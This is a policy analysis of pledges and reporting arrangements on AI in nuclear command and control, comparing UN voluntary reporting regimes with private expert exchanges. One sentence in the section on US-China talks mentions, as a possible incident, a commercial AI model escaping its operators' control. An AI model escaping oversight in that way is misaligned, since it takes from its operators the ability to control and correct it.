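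For nuclear questions, Pakistan chose the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Pakistan could block any decision there. Pakistan wanted governments to negotiate a commitment to human judgement in decisions on nuclear use, and a ban on using AI to target NC3 systems or manipulate their data. Its abstention on resolution 80/23 therefore does not mean that it rejects reporting to the UN. It had complained that the text left out dangers outside NC3, and its own proposals also cover conventional forces.

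### Rivals would not report honestly

No government said in its published explanation of the vote that rivals would file false reports on AI, so the argument has to be inferred from general complaints about secrecy. In their joint statement, France, Britain and the United States objected to one nuclear-weapon State's "significant and opaque build-up" without naming it. Three days later the American delegate said that China "rapidly and opaquely builds its nuclear forces" and accused Russia of testing new nuclear systems while the committee was meeting. The delegate added that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". A government with this view could easily expect honest states to complete a UN report on AI carefully and others to report whatever suited them.

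In the debate on Japan's disarmament resolution, China's delegate said that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and should vary with the size of a country's forces and its security situation. He rejected uniform standards. The military logic is that a country with fewer weapons has more to lose if an opponent learns where they are and how they operate. China's position would allow a voluntary report in its own words, but probably not a common questionnaire.

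Distrust is a serious objection to detailed reports. If Britain described its safeguards accurately and a rival submitted a false report, Britain would have revealed information and gained nothing in return. A one-sentence pledge carries little of this risk because it reveals almost nothing. A government can also lie as easily in its own white paper as in a report to the UN, so distrust of rivals is no reason to prefer national declarations.

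The United States has treated its rivals' declarations as worth having. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, French and British commitments to human control. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* quotes him as calling this "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour". About six months later, China joined the United States in a narrower pledge than the one the United States had already made.

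### What each pledge covers

France, Britain and the United States made the most detailed of the joint pledges in a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. They committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

"Informing" covers the sensors, the analysis and the lists of options that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the steps from composing the order to firing the weapon. The text describes the decision itself only as "sovereign", which assumes that a national leader makes it. The word "critical" is the weak point, because each government can decide which actions are critical and need not publish its answer. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly credits this wording only to France and Britain, but the United States had helped to write it and had repeated it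 with them a month earlier.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on much less when they met on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The text covers only the decision itself, and affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it. The affirmation matters mainly because China joined it. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 contains a broader but vaguer line, that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control. This line does not single out nuclear weapons, and an official could take ultimate responsibility afterwards for something a machine had done.

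About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint at a summit on responsible military AI in September 2024, including the United States, Britain and France but not Russia or China, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its nuclear clause repeats most of the 2022 wording. The main difference is that three governments committed themselves to maintaining human control in 2022, while the Seoul text calls it "especially crucial" to do so. States without nuclear weapons could therefore sign it, but a nuclear-armed state could also sign without promising anything about its own forces. By endorsing the blueprint, Pakistan accepted wording on information and execution that goes beyond its own submission, which refers only to decisions on nuclear use.

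The US Congress made it American policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that the use of AI "should not compromise" a principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The clause covers what happens after the President decides, when a person has to do something deliberate before a weapon is launched. It does not deal with how software shapes what the President knows beforehand. Because the policy is in a statute, it does not lapse when a President leaves office, but "should" makes it read more like guidance than a prohibition.

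India restated its position in the First Committee in October 2026. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* quotes Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who delivered the statement, as saying India supports the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" but did not extend the principle to the information behind that decision or to its execution.

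In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it uses AI in its strategic systems. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the table, "assumed" means that the text takes a human decision for granted without promising one.

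| Pledge | Decision to use | Information behind it | Execution | NC3 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Yes | Not mentioned | Unclear | No |
| France, Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | No |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | No |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
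| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 (clause on human action) | Assumed | No | Yes | No |
| United States, national report, May 2026 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

The claim that human control is already policy is true of the decision to use nuclear weapons and, for some governments, of the steps around it. But none of these pledges clearly covers NC3 as a whole, which is what the Assembly demanded in resolution 80/23.

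### When software ranks the threats

Suppose a government installs software that combines satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports, then ranks possible threats for its leader. In a crisis, the software ranks a suspected missile launch first and a report of a faulty satellite sensor ninth. The leader has six minutes, reads only the first three items and orders a strike, which crews carry out. The leader made the decision without reading about the faulty sensor because the software had ranked that report so low.

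This satisfies the China–US affirmation and India's statement because a human decided, and the clause in the American defence act because humans carried out the President's order. Britain's promise of political control and Russia's "decisive role" for human judgement also seem to allow it. The same would be true if the suspected launch had been sunlight reflecting off clouds, because none of these texts clearly addresses how the list was made.

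Under the 2022 joint statement and the Seoul blueprint, more depends on how the government runs the system. Ranking threats for a leader with six minutes to decide is surely "critical to informing" the decision, so people must control and be involved in the ranking. If an officer watches the incoming reports, can see why the software put the sensor fault ninth, and can move it to the top, the government has a good claim to be keeping its commitment. If the list goes straight to the leader's screen, the government probably isn't keeping it. The government could reply that the leader is the human involved and is free to read all nine items, but then the word "informing" would add nothing to a promise that a human decides.

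The American report of May 2026 is harder to apply. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions. The Trump administration's version applies "in all cases" and leaves out "critical", which closes one loophole. It also leaves out "all actions". That may only be tidier drafting, but a single officer somewhere between the sensors and the President might be enough to meet the commitment.

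The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", as the Arms Control Association notes. That definition makes sense for a weapon that fires at something, but it doesn't fit software that ranks warnings, because such software does not engage a target.

The case is harder still if an officer reviews the list but has only twenty seconds and cannot see the original sensor data. The government could say it has met every pledge in the table. To judge whether the officer has any real control, another government would need to know how much time the officer has, what the screen shows, and whether anyone has ever overruled the software in an exercise. None of the pledges provides this information.

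### What the pledges give other governments

Even so, the pledges are useful. India, Pakistan and all five NPT nuclear-weapon States have now publicly accepted that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their own officials and allies can hold them to that, and other states can compare successive versions of a pledge, such as the two American texts, and ask why they differ.

All of the pledges appear to be in force in late 2026, but some have firmer support than others. The three governments that made the 2022 statement jointly repeated it on 31 October 2025, and France cited it again in its report to the 2026 review conference. The clause in the American defence act remains policy unless Congress changes it, and India's statement is only days or weeks old.

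The China–US affirmation is less secure. The Arms Control Association still listed it in July 2026 and recorded no withdrawal, but Biden has left office, and the Trump administration stated American policy in its own report without mentioning China's part in the affirmation. The American endorsement of the Seoul blueprint also dates from the Biden administration. The United States has since voted against the wider UN text on military AI. That vote does not cancel the endorsement, but it suggests less interest in such agreements.

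The pledges contain little that would let an outsider tell whether a government is following them. They do not define "control" or "AI", or specify an office responsible for compliance, a test that software must pass, or the training an officer needs before overruling it. New Zealand, which voted for 80/23, made a similar complaint about nuclear transparency in general. Its delegate welcomed the nuclear-weapon States' greater engagement on transparency in NPT meetings but had yet to see new steps from them, such as additional figures on their weapons.

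The pledges also contain no arrangement for updates. A government can install new software or reword its promise without telling anyone. In November 2025 India told the First Committee that humans would take "decisions to use nuclear weapons", according to a machine-generated transcript. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which could include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads. By October India again referred only to the decision to use them. India may have narrowed its pledge, or different officials may have written the speeches. Other governments would have to ask India which explanation is correct, and it has made no commitment to answer.

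## The case for starting with small groups and expert exchanges

A government may be more willing to explain a change in its nuclear wording in a closed meeting than in front of 193 states. For this reason, supporters of a third view, mainly research institutes and former officials, think openness about AI in nuclear systems should begin among nuclear-armed states and reach the UN later.

The institutes do not reject the UN. Su and colleagues, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), come closest to stating this view in full in their October 2025 report. They expect the most in the short term from talks between two or a few governments, and think a UN body could follow "eventually". They would also welcome a UN study of the risks that states say worry them most. Seven months earlier, in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*,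 Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) had thought a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October, they and a fourth author considered such a forum unrealistic.

In her brief for the European Leadership Network, Saltini thinks talks between China and the United States are potentially "an ideal venue". But she also wants the European Union to lead a wider debate, AI to be on the NPT agenda, and states without nuclear weapons to take part. The institutes disagree with Mexico mostly about the order in which these steps should happen.

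### Why begin with a few states

In 2023 the United States dropped a promise of human control over nuclear use from its political declaration on responsible military AI so that more states would join. The preliminary version, published in February, had made the promise in the same language as a 2022 US statement with France and Britain. The promise was gone by November, when the United States opened the declaration to other governments. According to unnamed American officials whom Saltini cites, the United States removed it because some governments feared the language would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. Many of these governments were in the Global South or had joined the treaty that bans the weapons. The public explanation, which Su and colleagues quote in their March paper, was that the subject needed "much more discussion".

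The episode suggests that a nuclear commitment can be harder to keep in a large group. But ten months later, the Seoul blueprint won wide support with nearly the same wording and an added clause, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world free of nuclear weapons. Large groups can apparently agree on nuclear wording if it also mentions disarmament.

A small group of three governments introduced the wording in 2022, and the Seoul summit and the General Assembly later repeated it. But only the wording spread, so the states that later adopted it learned nothing new about anyone's command system.

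Secrecy is another reason to start small. Even inside a nuclear-armed government, few people know how its nuclear programme works, and Su and colleagues think states would need considerable trust before they could discuss safety procedures, let alone data. They also point out that the P5 might feel that any limits agreed through the NPT would put them at a disadvantage against India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which would not take part. That is a reason to prefer talks between pairs of rivals, or among all nine nuclear-armed states, to talks among the P5.

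### What governments could tell one another

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) has the longest list of options. It is a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with funding from the US State Department. The researchers interviewed scientists, engineers, policymakers and academics, and ran a table-top exercise in which players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds the players had to deal with AI that merged data streams, AI that supported decisions, and AI that helped with targeting. In one round an adversary attacked the decision-support software.

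A former senior American official who took part in the study gave the basic argument for sharing information: "Stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability." Participants proposed confidence-building measures during the exercise and the discussions around it, but the exercise did not test whether they would work. Wehsener and colleagues also say that China and Russia had largely avoided discussing the risks that new technologies pose to nuclear deterrence. The study is therefore better evidence of what people in the American debate would like to know about a rival's software than of what the rival would disclose.

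The least demanding proposal is a shared glossary, for which governments would explain their terms to each other and try to agree on definitions. This might help because AI researchers and policymakers in the exercise used "explainable" differently. The researchers meant that a system had technical methods for making its outputs understandable, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the output to them. Wehsener and colleagues warn that the two meanings could conflict in a nuclear crisis.

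Even "NC3" means different things in different countries. In China, according to the October report by Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while American usage includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, and directing forces. The same sentence about AI in NC3 could therefore refer to different systems in the two countries. The P5 published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. A similar one for AI would reveal almost nothing secret, so they would have little reason not to publish it.

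Exchanging policies would go further. In March, Su and colleagues suggested that all nuclear-armed states commit to human control and then tell one another which nuclear-related uses of AI worry them most, through regular talks or a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Russia might say it fears software that could find its mobile missile launchers, for example, and the United States might ask how much autonomy Poseidon would have. This would answer part of Russia's objection to the UN resolution, because the talks would cover the forces that make the software threatening. The October report adds a public step, in which governments would declare their strategies for AI in nuclear forces and the Security Council might endorse a declaration.

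Testing was a top priority for the players in the American exercise. They wanted to know where a system's data came from, whether anyone had tampered with it, and whether rivals were skipping tests in a rush to get their own systems working. Some distrusted the software but were willing to leave it on during the crisis to measure its accuracy. A rival would presumably want to know in advance that software might be left on for that reason.

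In an exchange of testing practice, engineers from one country would explain their methods to engineers from another, including how they organise red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Su and colleagues would start with allies, such as the members of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. The allies could develop common standards and later offer them to other nuclear-armed states.

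Giving rivals good advice on testing is risky because it also helps them build better weapons. A more reliable Russian warning network would make a false alarm less likely, which is good for Americans, but Russia could use the same methods to improve its targeting. The players recognised both effects. The technical experts among them thought states could agree on common benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. That seems plausible for the benchmarks, but a state's results would be harder to share because an attacker could use them to find weak systems.

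An incident channel carries notifications about particular events. If American software wrongly detected a Chinese launch, an officer in Washington could use the channel to explain the error before Beijing misread the American reaction. In their October report, Su and colleagues suggest adapting existing hotlines or setting up new ones for AI, which they say could be especially relevant for India and Pakistan. A hotline would have been too slow once the missiles were flying towards Nur Khan in May 2025, but it could have carried a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards. Wehsener and colleagues include channels ranging from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a shared line for the American, Russian and Chinese presidents.

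States could also agree to limit certain uses of AI, which would give governments something definite to report on. In October, Su and colleagues proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They thought the ban might have to include every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling a nuclear-capable drone conventional.

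Saltini wants research that would help the nuclear-weapon States agree on risk thresholds. The thresholds would depend on a model's technical weaknesses, where it sits in or near the command system, and how much human control and backup it has. Her guiding principle is that an AI failure must never have catastrophic consequences. If governments accepted such thresholds, a government could in principle report that a system met them without describing the system.

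Officials do not have to start these exchanges. Su and colleagues thought in March that informal talks might have to come first. Diplomats call these talks Track 2 when only unofficial experts take part and Track 1.5 when officials join them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have convened an expert dialogue on nuclear risks. Experts can try out a definition or a limit that no government has approved, then report the reaction to officials at home. However, a retired general's description of Russian practice does not commit Russia to anything.

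The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has also studied confidence-building measures for AI. The March paper cites UNIDIR's 2024 work, alongside the American study, to support several longer-term measures. These include joint data centres, centres for reducing the risk of AI incidents, and talks in which armed forces would tell each other about their doctrine and rules of engagement.

### The P5 and the American–Chinese talks

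The P5 have met to discuss nuclear doctrine and risk reduction since 2009, and the United States raised AI in NC3 in those discussions. It also tried to negotiate a joint commitment to human control, but Su and colleagues report that Russia was reluctant and that progress in the P5 talks had stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The five still had no joint declaration on the subject in October 2025.

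Officials from more than 40 states, including nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, also take part in a looser American initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND). One of its subgroups began to discuss AI in nuclear decision-making, but in February 2025 Saltini did not know whether it would continue.

China and the United States have gone further. Their delegations discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a communication channel with China for incidents and a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's name for AI. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except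 that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on the American term, so the difference suggests that a shared glossary may be harder to write than expected.

Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or explains what counts as an incident. ChinaTechNews compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but only to describe the type of link. It is unclear whether China could use it to report a fault in its early-warning software, or whether it is only for incidents such as a commercial model escaping its operators' control.

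In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. The reference to release suggests commercial models more than military ones. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that, before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi.

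After the meeting, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding seems to cover the decision to launch a nuclear strike, which would surely be a major military operation, but it does not clearly cover the software that informs that decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so Bessent's interview is the main evidence for it.

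The leaders also discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes Bessent on a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. It also reports that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Bessent described the nuclear discussion separately from the understanding on AI. None of these reports mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November was held separately or was the leaders' conversation itself.

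The P5 have discussed AI in nuclear systems without reaching any public agreement, and China and the United States have agreed on a channel that may not cover such systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working out these scenarios together would be a sensible task for the new dialogue, and Su and colleagues consider it necessary before states can develop specific measures.

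### Privacy and the states left out

The Shenzhen understanding shows the main weakness of small groups. Malta, for example, had no part in the conversation and has no text to read. If American and Chinese officials later disagree about what their leaders meant, other governments cannot tell who is right. A P5 meeting has a similar problem, because it leaves out India and Pakistan.

There is also no deadline for bringing the subject to the UN. A government that dislikes scrutiny could support private talks indefinitely and use them as a reason to refuse public reporting. Russia's record gives some grounds for this concern. Russia wants to keep the subject mainly among nuclear-armed states, but it was reluctant to make a commitment in that group too.

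Supporters of small groups reply that officials need privacy to speak frankly. An American officer might admit to a Chinese counterpart that a classifier had mistaken a satellite launch for a missile, but would be unlikely to put it in a document that every other rival could read. In their March paper, Su and colleagues doubted that CEND would ever reach a consensus, but thought its informal methods might allow frank discussion of risks and of how a crisis could escalate.

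This is a good argument for keeping faults and test results private, but a weaker one for keeping definitions and general policies private, since governments can publish those safely. Participants in private talks could also publish the date, attendees, topics and any agreed text while keeping the discussion confidential. Trump and Xi could have put their understanding into one written sentence, as Biden and Xi did in 2024, without revealing anything about their command systems.

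Outsiders also cannot tell whether P5 officials described real systems to one another in the private talks or repeated what their governments had already said in public. If they only repeated public positions, the P5 gave up public scrutiny for little benefit.

### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of UN reporting, of national declarations and of small groups mostly agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. They disagree partly about whether governments will file voluntary reports and whether the reports will reveal anything. Mexico and its co-sponsors hope that a public request will lead governments to disclose policies they would otherwise keep internal. A sceptic would expect some governments not to respond and others to repeat the existing pledge. The best available evidence is how governments responded to earlier voluntary requests at the UN.

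They also disagree about how much a government can say without giving away secrets. Russia considers the subject too sensitive for the General Assembly, the sponsors rely on their national security exception, and the institutes hope that rivals will share in confidence what they would not publish. Governments need fewer closed meetings if they can separate the facts that reassure others from those that help an attacker. Where the same facts do both, a government may have to withhold them even from a rival it trusts.

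States' claims are hard to check under all three approaches. Su and colleagues think the access needed to verify AI in nuclear systems is practically impossible to obtain, even between cooperating states. If they are right, a false statement is as hard to expose in a private meeting as in a UN document, although the meeting allows follow-up questions. The value of any report would then depend on whether other evidence, such as published budgets or military manuals, could support or contradict parts of it.

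The remaining disagreement is over who should receive the information. A government could send it to UNODA, an NPT meeting or a rival's defence ministry, or publish it at home. The best recipient probably depends on the content. A state can share a general policy with any government at little risk, but it might be able to share an account of a failed test safely with only one rival, or with none.

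## Whether states file voluntary UN reports, and what the reports reveal

Governments face no penalty for ignoring four existing requests for information, so their responses offer some guide to how they might respond if the UN asked for reports on AI in nuclear systems. The General Assembly renewed two of these requests, one about arms transfers and the other about military budgets, on 1 December 2025, the day it adopted resolution 80/23. Both are older than the request about AI and, unlike it, each has a form, a deadline and an office that collects the answers. Under the third, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have exchanged information about their laboratories every year since 1987. Under the fourth, governments have been naming officials since 2024 whom other states can contact about a cyberattack.

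### Arms transfers

The General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to the arsenal Iraq had bought abroad. Each year governments report the major weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. They can also report small arms, their total holdings and what they bought from domestic manufacturers. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) set the latest deadline at 31 May. UNODA puts the reports in a public database, and the Secretary-General sends them to the Assembly. The compilation in United Nations (2025) is 157 pages long.

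UNODA counts 175 states that have reported to the Register at least once. This total overstates current participation because it includes any government that filed once in the 1990s and then stopped. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) records that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told the board that some states were withdrawing from conventional arms reporting. The board thought the Register had kept its value partly through its links with the Arms Trade Treaty, whose parties must report on many of the same weapons.

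A party to the Arms Trade Treaty can have its treaty report passed on to UNODA instead of completing a second form. According to slides from the August 2026 conference of the treaty's parties, 41 of 70 reports for 2025 were passed on. The number was also 41 for each of the two previous years, so the treaty gives the Register a steady but not growing supply of reports. The treaty legally requires parties to report, but not every government does. *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a campaign group that monitors the treaty, found that only 68 per cent of parties had submitted a report for 2024 by the time the group began its analysis.

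Despite these gaps, UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. This is possible because either the exporter or the importer can report a transfer. If the largest exporters file fairly consistently, as UNODA says they do, their reports also show what many importers that do not file have bought.

### When the seller and the buyer disagree

When both the exporter and the importer file reports, an outsider can compare their entries. Suppose one government reports exporting 60 armoured combat vehicles to another in 2025, and the buyer reports importing 48. The outsider learns that both governments acknowledge a transfer of at least 48 vehicles, but the difference of 12 still has to be explained.

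The seller may have shipped the last 12 in December and the buyer may have received them in January. In that case they should appear in the buyer's return for 2026. If they don't, the 12 might be armoured ambulances on the same chassis, which the seller counted as combat vehicles and the buyer did not. The buyer might also have passed them to an ally or a militia and chosen not to report them. A journalist or a foreign ministry cannot tell from the two returns which of these happened, but can see exactly what to ask and whom to ask. UNODA publishes both numbers because it has no mandate to decide who is right.

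If the buyer files nothing, the outsider still has the seller's figure of 60 but cannot check it against the buyer's. If the seller files nothing either, the Register has no record of the vehicles.

AI software in a warning network usually has no second party of this kind. If a government writes a missile classifier in its own laboratories or buys one from a domestic company, nothing crosses a border, so no foreign government has an entry to compare with its report. The closest equivalent in the Register is the voluntary information on weapons that a state makes for itself. If a government reports buying 200 tanks from its own factory, no importer can confirm or contradict the report, though satellites might at least photograph the tanks.

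An ally that hosts a radar or shares warning data may know something about the software behind it, and a contractor certainly does. But an ally would have little reason to contradict its protector in a UN document, and the contractor's staff work under secrecy laws. A report on AI would therefore lack the cross-check that has made the arms register most useful to outsiders.

### Military budgets

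The Assembly began asking for spending figures in the early 1980s, as part of an effort to persuade governments to cut their military budgets. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) set a deadline of 30 April for returns covering the latest fiscal year. Governments can choose how much detail to give. The standardized form is a large grid that divides spending by service and purpose, with separate lines for items such as ships, electronics and nuclear warheads. The simplified form has four rows: personnel, operations, procurement and construction, and research. A government can also send a single total, or a nil report if it spent nothing.

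The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) contains returns from 62 governments, about a third of the membership. Of these, 23 used the standardized form, 23 used the simplified form, seven gave a single figure, eight filed nil reports and one used another format. At the same stage of reporting, 57 governments had replied in 2024 and 64 in 2023. Late returns raised those totals to 60 and 69.

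UNODA makes a fair effort to get states to report. In 2025 it wrote to every member state in February, emailed reminders in March and April, and posted more on social media. It also ran a training workshop with SIPRI, which more than 40 officials attended. Some governments would presumably have forgotten to file without the reminders. Still, roughly two-thirds of UN members did not reply, even though they had a choice of easy forms.

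The simpler forms probably keep some governments reporting, but they provide less information. Armenia's return gives a single figure, spending of about 549 billion drams in 2024, and doesn't show what the country bought. Returns on the longer, standardized form can also lack detail. That form has eleven lines for types of equipment, but Australia put its entire procurement budget of 14.1 billion Australian dollars under "other". Austria reported 1.1 billion euros of procurement and left all eleven lines blank.

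The UN circulated Albania's return to all member states with a discrepancy in the table and no note to explain it. The total for military construction is 410 million lek higher than the sum of the items below it. The gap is only about one per cent of Albania's military spending, and either an official in Tirana or a typesetter in New York may have left out an entry. The UN would presumably circulate a report on military AI that contained a contradiction in the same way.

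Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, France and Israel, appear in the 2025 compilation. France completed the standardized form, and Israel gave a single figure. The three largest military spenders, the United States, China and Russia, are missing, although any of them may have replied after the compilation went to print.

A state that does not file a UN report is not necessarily being secretive. The United States and Britain publish detailed defence budgets, and researchers can learn far more from those than from the UN form. The two governments may see little reason to report the same information again to UNODA. Either might also decide not to file a UN report on AI, which would matter less if its published AI policy were as detailed as its defence budget.

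### Biological laboratories

The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their biological work. They widened the exchange in 1991, and six forms remain, covering laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, legislation, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine factories. The forms are due each 15 April at the convention's Implementation Support Unit, a four-person team in UNODA's Geneva office that the parties fund entirely.

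Participation was poor for a long time. Only 17 governments sent returns in 1987, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025), and the yearly number reached 105 in 2023, the first time it passed 100, and a record 113 in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reported 108 returns by 12 September 2025 and forecast a new record. The convention has 189 parties, so fewer than two-thirds had filed by that date.

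The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave delegates a fuller account in August 2025, recorded in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). He said the number of parties that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Nine governments had sent their first return that year, and 63 had filed in each of the previous six years. Since 2022 the unit had held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties. It had launched a new electronic platform in 2024, but most governments still sent their forms by email.

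The training probably helped, but it does not explain the whole increase. Richard Guthrie, who has followed BWC meetings for many years, writes in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) that submissions had been rising for about a decade, apart from a dip in 2017. The main obstacles are of a kind that training can address. National officials told the unit that they lacked technical knowledge, staff and time. Many had no legal authority to demand the necessary information from other ministries. In a poll at a workshop in late 2024, a third of the officials who answered said they spent more than two weeks on their country's return.

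That work can help the government that does it. Guthrie argues that collecting the data makes a government check whether it knows about all the relevant activities on its territory, and brings together officials who rarely discuss the convention. His observation gives some support to the similar hope for AI policies, but he does not measure the effect.

Fewer people seem to benefit from reading the returns. In the same poll, 29 per cent of the officials said they never looked at other countries' returns and 30 per cent hardly ever did. Only 7 per cent read them regularly, which is perhaps four of the roughly 60 people who answered. These officials had travelled to Geneva for a workshop on the subject, so they were probably more interested than most. Intelligence agencies, which don't answer polls, may well read the returns more closely.

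The public cannot read most of the returns. Each government decides whether its forms are open to everyone or only to other parties, and in 2025 about 65 per cent chose to restrict them. Restriction may make governments more willing to file, and to write more when they do, but it also prevents independent researchers from comparing the returns with scientific publications or satellite images. Restricting AI reports could be more harmful than restricting these returns, because outsiders who study software and procurement may be better placed than most foreign ministries to notice an implausible claim.

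Matthew Shearer of Johns Hopkins University and his co-authors, who drew on 53 interviews, report that the value of the forms has been limited by factors including restricted access, low participation, a lack of analysis, and concerns about whether returns are complete and accurate. Feakes told delegates that the forms were not designed for judging compliance. Guthrie reports broad agreement that they lack the detail needed for that.

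It is hard to fix this without losing participants. Guthrie asks whether forms that take less effort would still contain valuable information, and whether more demanding ones would reduce the number of returns. Japan has promoted a compromise in which a government starts with the forms it can complete and adds the others in later years. The parties have struggled to agree on changes to the content. They last revised the forms substantially in 1991 and made minor changes in 2011, and biology has advanced a good deal since then. A form about AI would become outdated much faster if amending it took as long.

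### Contacts for cyber incidents

States are asked for less under the UN cyber measures. In 2013 and 2015, groups of government experts recommended that states exchange national points of contact and create a directory of them, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). In 2022, states agreed to set one up. Before it opened, UNIDIR (2023) examined existing disarmament and cybersecurity directories, looked for recurring problems, and surveyed all member states on how they wanted the new one to work. The directory is one of eight cyber confidence-building measures that states developed between 2022 and 2024, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*.

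A government joins the directory by nominating diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can contact during an incident. If malicious software shuts down a power station, for example, an official can ask a counterpart in the country the software seems to come from whether the government there knows about it. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* reported that 92 states had named contacts when UNODA announced the launch of the directory and its online portal. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* reports that more than 120 have joined since the official launch in May 2024.

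The directory passed 100 members within a couple of years, while the biological forms took 36 years to reach 100 returns. The comparison favors the directory, because a government only has to nominate its contacts once and keep the names current, whereas it has to compile a biological return every year. Naming an official also reveals no sensitive information, and in return the government can look up other members' contacts.

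The number of members is weak evidence that the directory works, because a contact may have changed jobs or may lack the authority to say anything useful in a crisis. Vanuatu's delegate made a similar point at a United Nations meeting on cybersecurity, speaking for small administrations in which the same few officials have to operate several such channels. The delegate said that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used", not on how many channels exist.

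Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* notes that the working group that created the directory ended in July 2025. The directory has remained in place, and states have continued to discuss it in a new UN mechanism. But a directory does not produce reports, so an equivalent for nuclear AI would not show what software a state uses.

### Missing, empty and false reports

The most common problem with a reporting system is that governments send nothing, and participation figures capture only this problem. The clearest case is the 35 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that had never submitted a return by August 2025. Many of them may lack staff, since the number has fallen as the convention's support unit has trained more people. Seven nuclear-armed states were missing from the 2025 compilation of military budgets, and a staff shortage is not a plausible reason for most of them.

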